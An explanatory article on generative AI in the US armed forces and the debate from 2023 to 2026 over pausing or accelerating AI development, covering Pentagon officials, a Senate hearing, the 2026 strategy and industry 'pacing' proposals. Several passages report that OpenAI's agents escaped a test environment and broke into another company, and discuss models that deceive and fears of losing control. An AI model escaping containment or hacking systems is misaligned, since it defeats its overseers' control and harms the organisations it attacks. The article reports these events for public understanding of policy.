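# Generative AI in the armed forces and the dispute over pausing or accelerating its development

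## What the Pentagon said in 2023 and what a pause would mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code, audio or video in response to a prompt. Within months of OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people were arguing over how far armed forces should use such software and whether companies should temporarily stop making it more powerful. The two arguments came together in the spring of 2023, when a group of technologists asked AI laboratories to pause this work for at least six months. Senior officials at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) publicly replied that a pause would be a mistake. By 2026 the Pentagon was offering its staff commercial models through an internal portal, GenAI.mil, and its AI chief was rejecting new calls to slow down.

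Broadly, some people in this dispute want to speed up development, some want to pause or slow it, and others want to continue it but restrict how soldiers and intelligence officers use the models. Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether China and Russia would keep going if American firms stopped, how much each newer model adds to military strength, and how far a commander can rely on its output. They also disagree about whether anyone can detect misuse in time and what happens to safety research when armed forces become large customers.

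### What a language model does

A large language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It takes a text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it replies to a request instead of just continuing it. To write a reply, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text, recomputes the probabilities, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

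No step in this basic procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The model can therefore produce a false statement that resembles true ones and reads just as fluently, which people in the field call a hallucination.

The Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a memorandum the deputy secretary of defense sent to the Pentagon's leadership that August, described the models' output as so detailed and seemingly coherent that it would once have needed a human author. Defence officials saw both an attraction and a danger in this ability. It is clearly useful to a large bureaucracy, but also to anyone who wants to flood a country with propaganda or to write malicious code without the necessary skill.

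The Pentagon already had many AI projects of other kinds. Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*, cites a federal watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, which counted at least 685 in early 2021, several of them tied to major weapons. A halt to the largest language models would not have affected most of that work.

### What the open letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for the pause in an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The letter reached the news a week later, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

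The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", which was then OpenAI's newest model and about a week old. The halt was to start at once, last at least six months, be public and verifiable, and include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the halt, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

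The letter's proposed pause had wide exemptions. Laboratories could still train models up to the level of GPT-4, and companies could keep selling their existing products. The signatories wrote that they did not want to pause AI development in general, and they urged laboratories to focus on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust. The letter does not mention armed forces.

The signatories warned that AI could flood information channels with propaganda and falsehood, automate jobs (including fulfilling ones), produce nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people, and lead to a loss of control over civilisation. They also objected that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control, and that unelected technology executives were making decisions that belonged to everyone. OpenAI had written that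 at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

The call for a pause had two weaknesses that matter for the military argument. First, the signatories didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4" by an amount of computing or a test score, so a laboratory could have disputed whether its next model counted. Second, the precedents they offered for a society halting a dangerous technology were human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or harmful) and eugenics. None of these seems closely comparable to a technology that rival armies openly want, and Pentagon officials raised that point directly.

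### The Baltimore conference

John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, responded to the letter on 3 May 2023 at TechNet Cyber, a Baltimore conference held by AFCEA, a nonprofit association for military communications and electronics. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* quotes him as saying, "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas."

That argument assumes that rivals would carry on, that six months would be enough for them to gain something that matters, and that a lead in this technology is worth having. Sherman did not argue for the second or third assumption in his reported remarks. The first does not fit well with the signatories' proposal, because they wanted all key actors to halt and Sherman described Americans stopping alone. Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* reports that he suggested a global halt would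 be virtually impossible, which was apparently his reply to this problem. If he was right, his objection stands because only a unilateral halt was possible, but otherwise it does not address what the signatories proposed.

He also had some reservations about the technology, telling the same audience that for decisions with real outcomes the department had to think differently "and not just drink the Kool-Aid".

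Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first Chief Digital and AI Officer, backed Sherman in stronger terms in a separate keynote: "if we stopped for six months, we're going to lose that leadership." Martell was a former professor at the Naval Postgraduate School who had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft. He asked his listeners to think back six months, and the comparison had some force because ChatGPT was not yet open to the public then. But it is weak evidence about a military lead, since Martell gave no measure of the lead and named no close rival. In the same appearance, he said that clean data and a dashboard would satisfy most of the demand for "AI" that reached his office, since commanders mainly wanted to know where their people and tanks were. If that was so, a six-month delay in the next language model would have affected most of those commanders very little in the short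 run.

Reporters focused on another of Martell's remarks. Asked what he thought of generative AI, he said he was "scared to death". He feared that people would trust the models too much, while the companies selling them had not built in proper safeguards and users had no way to validate the output. He argued that people tend to treat a source as an authority when it answers fluently and confidently. He said Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, feared something like Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but he did not share that fear.

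Martell illustrated this with a test in which someone posed as a girl asking a chatbot about a first date. The chatbot kept giving cheerful advice after the user said she was 13 and the man was 45. Martell concluded that the program lacks the context any adult brings to those ages. The failure could equally be due to missing safeguards, which a company can add without giving the program any deeper understanding. Martell wanted both problems fixed, so the distinction did not trouble him, but which one caused the failure affects how much a newer model might help.

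Martell and the letter's signatories disagreed about what the models are. Martell insisted that a language model "does not reason". The signatories held that such systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* by Bubeck and colleagues. Martell's description gives reason to worry about credulous users, and the signatories' about the next training run. Both sides feared propaganda and proposed surprisingly similar remedies. The signatories had asked for watermarks and other marks of origin to separate real material from synthetic. Martell told a room full of software vendors, "don't just sell us the generation. Work on detection", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's AI Chief Is 'Scared to Death' of ChatGPT*. He said of the department, "We are behind in that fight", in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer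 'scared to death' of potential for AI* (2023).

Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, director of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, was more cheerful. He had opened his keynote the day before with a generative program that imitated his voice and delivered his first remarks, and he told reporters that he was not scared of the technology. He opposed a pause for the same reasons as Sherman but disagreed about who would benefit from generative AI. According to MeriTalk's summary, Skinner thought it would help America's adversaries less than it would help novices write malware and similar tools. He did not explain why, but he probably meant that a program that writes middling code is of great help to an amateur and little use to a state with skilled hackers.

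Skinner's two claims are in slight tension. If adversary states gain least from the models, then their refusal to pause harms the United States less than Sherman's argument requires. Skinner could answer that what matters is how well each side learns to use the technology, and he did describe the race that way. But competing to use existing models well is different from competing to train bigger ones.

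Officials also disagreed about how useful generative AI would be right away. Stephen Wallace, the agency's chief technology officer, was thinking of using it for back-office work, drafting contracts and labelling data. Martell said AI tools for labelling data just didn't work and human experts had to do it.

On 24 May Sherman repeated this position at GEOINT, a geospatial intelligence symposium in St. Louis. He said some people had advocated "taking a knee for six months", and he rejected the idea for both the Department of Defense and the intelligence community. Demarest reports that he warned a pause risked ceding the lead to China or Russia. Sherman added that the United States and its allies took pride in applying AI responsibly, in ways that China and Russia did not. His case against a pause therefore rests partly on the claim that the United States would behave better than its rivals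 if it led.

Officials made all of these remarks in speeches or to reporters, and none was written policy. The Pentagon had no formal say over the request, which the signatories had addressed to laboratories. The White House was meanwhile pursuing oversight without a halt. On 4 May, according to Nextgov, Vice President Kamala Harris convened four technology chief executives to discuss risks, while the administration announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes and a commitment by leading firms to support independent testing. The Pentagon followed in August with the memorandum that set up Task Force Lima, a group inside Martell's office, to study uses and risks. DefenseScoop later reported interim guidance for all parts of the department. Both documents concerned how the department itself should handle the models.

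### Halting development, release or use

"Pause" had by then come to cover acts that different people would carry out for different reasons.

A halt to development stops the training of new models beyond some level, and only the organisations that train such models can carry it out. The letter asked only for this kind of halt.

Under a halt to public release, a company could still finish a model and supply it to an army, but could not offer it to general customers. The letter's wording would not have required such a halt, so a laboratory could still have sold a model it had already trained in secret.

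In a halt to use, an organisation tells its own staff not to use a tool that people elsewhere continue to use.

The fears voiced that spring point to different kinds of halt. The novices who worried Skinner depend on products that anyone can open in a browser, so a halt to release would affect them most. Martell's concern about officials who trust the tools too much is about how the tools are used. Only the signatories' fear of losing control of a system more capable than any that exists now calls for a halt to development.

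On 29 September 2023, four months after Sherman's "no" in St. Louis, Lisa Costa, chief technology and innovation officer of the US Space Force, signed a memo that stopped its members from using generative AI at work. Reuters' *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the memo banned such tools on government computers until her office formally approved them, citing "data aggregation risks". The risk is that many harmless pieces of information, once stored together on one company's servers, can reveal something that none reveals alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban* describes the scope slightly differently, as a ban on entering government data into generative tools without approval.

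Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that Costa predicted in the same memo that generative AI "will undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce", but cited cybersecurity, data handling and procurement rules as reasons to wait.

The Navy had taken a less drastic step earlier in September. Its acting chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, warned in a memo that the models save every prompt, so a sailor's question could give away an operation. Federal News Network reported that she also required people to verify and validate the tools, but praised their potential to carry out some tasks with unprecedented speed. She advised against operational use until the Navy had investigated the security requirements and approved the tools within controlled environments.

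That caution lasted well beyond six months. In January 2025, the Navy told sailors to avoid the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A spokesman described this to Stars and Stripes (2025) as the latest application of standing guidance, and the September 2023 memo was still in effect. But *Army Advocates Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Soldiers* (2024) found the services divided by July 2024, with the Army encouraging the use of generative AI tools for administrative writing.

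Pentagon leaders rejected a pause in May, but by October one service had imposed a temporary ban and another had called for strict caution. These positions are consistent because the letter sought to pause AI development, while Costa and Rathbun restricted only their own services' use of it. Their restrictions did nothing to slow OpenAI or Google and needed no treaty with Beijing. Sherman's argument about adversaries, which he meant to defeat the letter, does not defeat such restrictions in the same way. A service that adopts useful software late may fall behind a rival that adopts it early, but it can lift its own ban at any time, whereas a laboratory that pauses while competitors train larger models has to catch up afterwards.

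### What "threat detection" covers

Sherman and Martell rejected a pause and called for better tools to detect harm, a phrase that also has several meanings. Martell shifted between two of them in a single answer at Baltimore. He said that people believe ChatGPT even when it is wrong, which makes it a perfect tool for disinformation, and that the department needed tools to detect "when that's happening".

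If "that" is disinformation, the task is to find out who or what produced a message and why. Martell described this task when he asked the audience to work out how to tell that someone was using generative AI "to sway us". One approach is a watermark, in which the developer's software steers its choice of words into a statistical pattern that a matching program can later find. This helps only where the developer cooperates, and a foreign intelligence service running its own model has no reason to. Checking whether the message is true does not show who produced it or why, because a machine can write a true sentence as part of a deceptive campaign and a person can write a false one by hand.

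If "that" means the model being wrong, the user already knows that a machine wrote the text and needs to know whether to believe it. The tools for this are tests with known answers, human review, and monitoring after purchase. Martell especially pressed for monitoring. He said that a model learns from old data, so it is out of date by the time the customer gets it, and the customer needs tools to measure whether it still performs well.

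The malware Skinner discussed fits neither case. Defenders detect a cyberattack by watching code, accounts and network traffic for hostile behaviour, so it makes little practical difference to them whether a person or a program wrote the code. Skinner wanted generative AI in the defensive systems and asked industry to help.

A tool that succeeds at one of these tasks may be useless for another. A perfect detector of machine-written text would not find errors in an intelligence summary already known to be machine-written. How well existing tools perform each task is a separate question. An official who says detection can substitute for a pause should specify which kind of detection.

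### Names

The Pentagon created Martell's office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), in December 2021 by merging four older bodies, and it became fully operational in June 2022 (FedScoop, *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office*). The abbreviation also refers to the official who heads the office. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Cameron Stanley, its head since January 2026, said in the announcement that the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", and the announcement promised that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

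The new name follows President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines the new term as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, but the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out that only Congress can enact one.

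Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, notes that "superintelligence" normally refers to hypothetical systems that would surpass human-level general intelligence, and that the order to rename the office marks no technical milestone. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Marine Corps told its personnel in October that the term covers the same technologies as before, under the same rules on security and responsible use.

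Vincent found that the office's redesigned website now lists only Stanley and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the Palantir command-and-control software that the office oversees. The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, but formally changing the name requires an act of Congress, so both names refer to the same institution in documents from 2025 and 2026.

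## The case for continuing and speeding up

People who want American companies to keep training more powerful models, or to do it faster, usually rely on four claims:

1. Rivals, above all China, will not stop.
2. If the United States stops while they carry on, it loses its lead.
3. The lead matters in war.
4. Developers and armed forces can deal with the risks while development continues.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If China would stop too, a pause might do little harm. If a better language model makes hardly any difference to an army, losing the lead is mainly a commercial problem. And if nobody can deal with the risks in time, the leading country may be the first to suffer them.

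Few people defend all four at once. Sherman's remarks in Baltimore were mostly about rivals carrying on, and Martell's were about losing the lead. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, spoke before either of them, at a congressional hearing on 30 March 2023, just after the open letter reached the news. He warned against pausing AI development and, as MeriTalk reported, said that the United States "must keep improving its capabilities in this area".

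### The Senate hearing of April 2023

Three witnesses discussed a pause at more length on 19 April 2023, before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The official transcript is *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Jason Matheny was president of RAND and had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. RAND is a nonprofit that runs research centres for the Secretary of Defense, the Army and the Air Force. Shyam Sankar was chief technology officer of Palantir. Josh Lospinoso, a former Army cyber officer, ran a cybersecurity company called Shift5.

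Sankar and Lospinoso worked for firms that could expect to profit if the Pentagon bought more AI. Sankar asked the Pentagon to spend at least 5 percent of its budget on "capabilities that will terrify our adversaries". They may still be right, but the senators heard from nobody who favoured the pause.

Senator Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's senior Republican, raised the open letter. He thought the greater risk was to pause while near-peer competitors leapt ahead, because AI would be "the determining factor in all future great power competition". He then asked whether anyone could expect those competitors to pause, and what would happen if the United States slowed down and they didn't.

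Matheny answered that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to arrange, and that it was unclear how the United States would use the time. Sankar asked "what is going to be different in five months and 29 days", apart from having ceded the advantage. Lospinoso called a pause unworkable, and said adversaries would keep developing while the United States gave up its leadership on ethics and norms and weakened its industry.

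The letter's signatories had an answer to Sankar's question. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules. He may have been right that this was too little time. But it is a little odd to claim that a rival could gain a serious advantage in six months while safety researchers could achieve nothing. One could defend both claims by saying that training a bigger model is a fairly predictable engineering job and making one safe is not, but nobody at the hearing argued that.

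Much of the testimony was about adoption. Sankar complained that the armed forces could not use any leading language model on a secret or top-secret network. Lospinoso said that most major weapons could not host AI and that most of the data they generated was lost because nobody collected it. Rounds's example of AI in battle was the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, in which, he said, loitering munitions selected their targets without a human order. That war took place two years before ChatGPT, and the munitions were not language models. The example may be a good reason to invest in some kind of military AI, but it is weak evidence about how much harm a halt in training beyond GPT-4 would do.

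### "Cannot be enforced" and "should not be done"

Defense Daily summarized the three witnesses as saying that a pause was neither feasible nor militarily advisable. A person can hold either objection without the other.

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that the worst result for the United States would be to stop training larger models while China continues. They disagree about whether it would be better for both countries to stop or for both to race. Some people would prefer that both stop, and oppose a pause only because they doubt China would keep its word. A reliable way to check compliance would remove their objection, but it would not persuade people who would rather race in any case.

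Matheny objected mainly on grounds of enforcement, although he also had doubts about how to use the time, which would apply even with a perfect inspection system. Sankar argued almost entirely that a pause was unwise. Lospinoso objected on both grounds.

Even with full compliance, the letter's proposal could have narrowed the American lead. This is a good reason to think the proposal unwise, though none of the witnesses gave it. Laboratories could still train models up to the level of GPT-4, so a Chinese company below that level could have kept improving its models while the leading American laboratories waited. A halt to all training would have avoided this problem, but the signatories did not ask for one.

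Later in the hearing Matheny offered what he called "the strongest argument for a pause". He feared that someone would use AI to make cyber or biological weapons that had no reliable defence, and he thought they would most likely use a model stolen from the United States or built with American chips and equipment. A pause would give American laboratories time to improve their security. This argument weakens the claim that a pause would give up the American lead. If a rival can steal a new model soon after an American company trains it, training it quickly helps the rival too, and a company that stops to secure its computers may protect the lead better than one that carries on.

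The witnesses also accepted the need for some regulation of developers. Matheny called for a licensing regime and for laws requiring companies to report very large training runs. Sankar said he would welcome regulation, and wanted the Pentagon to learn the models' weaknesses by red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Lospinoso said regulation was needed, "unfortunately". In 2023, then, people who rejected a pause still took the claim about managing risk seriously and had fairly specific ideas about how to manage it.

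### The January 2026 strategy

Martell held a similar position that year. He opposed a pause but wanted better safeguards and tools to monitor the models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, took a very different position in January 2026. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, lists three coordinated memoranda of 9 January and a speech on 12 January.

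In the main memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the whole department to become "AI-first". Staff are to ask how they would have designed a process or tactic if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way rather than only add software to existing routines. If an exercise or experiment makes no meaningful use of AI, the department's budget analysts will review its funding.

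Hegseth also set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

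Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly under the department's research and engineering chief. It can waive "non-statutory" requirements, meaning rules that do not come from a law passed by Congress. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* says this power covers any such requirement that slows the delivery of AI. The "blockers" listed in the memorandum include contracting and hiring rules, testing, certification, and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. The board could therefore waive a test required only by department policy, but not one required by law. Hegseth said in his speech that "we are blowing up" barriers, including obstacles in testing and contracting, according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

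Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". This rule ties the Pentagon to the commercial race more closely than any other. The 30 days start when a company releases a model, so a laboratory that holds one back doesn't break the rule. But companies that want Pentagon business now have a reason to prepare for fast delivery. Unless the department's testers get access before release, they have at most a month to test each new model if the department is to meet the deadline.

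Hegseth's reasoning was that moving too slowly is more dangerous for the department than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting a model to do what its makers and users intend. The 2023 witnesses had said that the country could manage the risks while it continued development, whereas Hegseth said that it should accept some of them because delay is worse.

That could be true in particular cases. If a new model finds holes in military networks that older tools miss, those holes stay open while the military waits to use it. But he didn't estimate either risk, and he made a single comparison for the whole department. An imperfectly aligned model that drafts contracts should surely be judged separately from one that helps direct strikes.

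The claim that the armed forces can handle the risks as they go also depends on someone being able to notice if it is wrong. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office then dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The article concludes that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs. If that is right, the claim was weaker in 2026 than in 2023, though the models had become far more capable.

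The services took the same position. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wrote in his foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* that "we must accelerate", and told leaders to move from deliberate experimentation to use across the organisation.

### The refusals of September 2026

By September 2026, the heads of some companies that made the models were asking for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for one on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

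President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026), he called the prospect of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. He also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Pentagon posted a graphic promising "Americanism, not effective altruism", referring to a philanthropic movement in which many people worry that AI will cause human extinction. House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder, saying that a moratorium was impossible because China would overtake the United States, but that the country also had to make sure the models were safe.

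David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, took a position that does not fit the four claims well. He told the laboratories that if their unreleased models frightened them, he supported their decision to slow down, but they should stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. If any pause would make the country lose its lead, a voluntary one should too. Sacks may have been assuming that other American firms would carry on, so a pause by one company would set back only that company. That would explain his remark, but it would also mean that a laboratory acting alone could do little to slow the field.

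Meink argued mainly that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably among the most important things the United States had to do, militarily and economically. *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, cites Politico for his remarks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, objected that an AI that escapes control and damages computer systems is as dangerous to the Pentagon as to anyone else.

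National Security Agency officials had given a more concrete reason the month before. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they argued that without Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, the agency would find it far harder to detect and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The government was also testing how well Mythos could break into heavily protected foreign networks. This is one example of a recent model doing military work, and it involves the kind of capability that worries people who want a slowdown.

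Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, conceded that any technology carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reports. He was speaking at an event in Washington on 23 September, hours before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due in the United States. He said that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, which would be about two-thirds of the department's staff. Perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI before the portal opened, he said.

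"Disarmament" is slightly inaccurate, because an army that disarms gives up weapons it has, while those two million people could have kept using the same models during a development pause. Stanley presumably meant that a country that stands still while its rival advances ends up in the same position as one that disarms. That depends on how long the pause lasts and how quickly the rival moves. He gave a figure for neither, and he also said of the American technology industry, "It's going to stay ahead."

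### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the accord, which was the administration's alternative to a slowdown, development would continue and companies would check their own work.

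IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company agrees to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the company must also make sure its models do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

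This is more than Hegseth offered in January, since it at least says who is supposed to look for problems. But it is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

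None of the four layers requires a company to slow its training or sets a level of danger at which it must stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei could sign them without withdrawing his call for a slower pace, because they do not address pace. The companies made all the commitments, and the Pentagon, which decides how soldiers use the models, made none.

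### What a lead is for, and stopping together

At the White House that day, Trump said that the race would have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. A better argument for staying ahead is based on safety, because a comfortable lead gives a laboratory time to be careful. A laboratory that is level with its nearest rival may feel that it cannot spare a week for testing a model, but one that is a year ahead can spend three months on it and still be first.

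The country that leads in AI may also set the standards for it. Matheny told the senators that he wanted democracies to stay ahead, and that allies were looking to the United States for guidance on safeguards. Sankar pointed out that China had already said generative models must display "socialist characteristics" and must not help anyone overthrow the state. He feared that models built under such rules might become the world's standard AI.

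The point about standards is weaker than it looks, because the most capable model may not be the most widely used. A cheap model that is slightly less capable could spread a country's rules more widely.

The argument about time is stronger, but it supports slowing down at some stage. A lead makes no one safer unless the leader uses some of it to be cautious. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that speed wins, which leaves no obvious time to slow down. If Stanley is right that American companies will stay ahead, they already have some room to do so. A supporter of acceleration could reply that nobody knows how big the lead is, or that it is wiser to save it for later, when the models will be more dangerous. That seems reasonable, but it requires some idea of when that will be, and neither Stanley nor Trump offered one.

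The most direct objection to the whole case is that an argument against pausing alone does not rule out a joint pause, which the signatories of the 2023 letter had proposed. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. He had already called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause, to which Stanley's point about unilateral disarmament does not apply.

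The usual reply, which Matheny has made, is that neither side could check whether the other was keeping an agreement to pause. He told the senators that AI lacks the conventional intelligence signatures that distinguish harmless from malicious use, so an analyst watching a data centre from outside may not be able to tell what it is for. If that is still true, a government that signed a pause would have to trust its rival to comply.

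But Matheny also proposed measures to the same senators that would make checking easier. He wanted companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, cloud providers to identify their customers, and intelligence agencies to collect far more on foreign AI infrastructure. He also proposed research into built-in chip controls that would stop anyone from training a large model without security safeguards. He offered these as ways to protect an American lead, but inspectors of a joint pause would want most of the same tools.

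## The case for pausing or slowing down

Most people who want AI development to slow down fear that companies will build systems they cannot control. They disagree about who should stop and whether China has to stop as well. Some would halt advanced development in the United States first and negotiate with other countries afterwards. Others want American companies to slow down only as much as they can without losing their lead. A third group wants the rival powers to make an agreement that each side can verify.

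Stanley's complaint about "unilateral disarmament" is weaker against a slowdown that keeps the United States in the lead than against a halt by the United States alone. But the proposals that best answer his objection also depend most on conditions their supporters don't control. Such a slowdown requires a large enough lead, and an agreement requires Beijing's consent.

### The July letter

Employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counts 1,224 signatories and says that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. They warned of "a real risk" that developers would lose the ability to understand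 or control the resulting systems, a passage that Bernie Sanders later quoted, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026).

Employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as preparation in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Someone who thinks it never will could still sign, which may be why two competing companies found the request easy to endorse. It is still useful to people who want more, because a government that decided to slow down in an emergency would need a way to check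 who was complying.

The request covers AI that automates AI research. It does not mention armed forces or classified projects, so it is unclear whether a government laboratory would have to keep to the same pace as a commercial one.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published six weeks later, calls for an actual slowdown for two reasons. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

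He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government help.
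3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He wrote that this "pacing does not mean halting model training".

Amodei also answered the question Sankar put to the Senate in 2023 about what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks the objection was fair then, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous system goes wrong. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about this from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His answer is reasonable, but it assumes that later models will fail in similar ways.

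The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's. Anthropic has separately argued that democracies should secure a "commanding lead" by 2028. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

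If American companies lead China by only six months, taking an extra year would put them behind unless chip controls slow China by at least as much. Amodei presumably hopes they will, but the controls could also make Beijing less willing to cooperate on his third step.

None of the three steps he lists mentions military or classified work. The first would be the hardest to apply to such work, because an evaluator with an ordinary employee's access would not see a classified project without a security clearance.

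Amodei's November sequel outlines legislation that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Some critics find his whole approach too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example on safety, and so encourages other companies to race too.

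According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk backed Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, which would halt only their release.

### The Sanders bill

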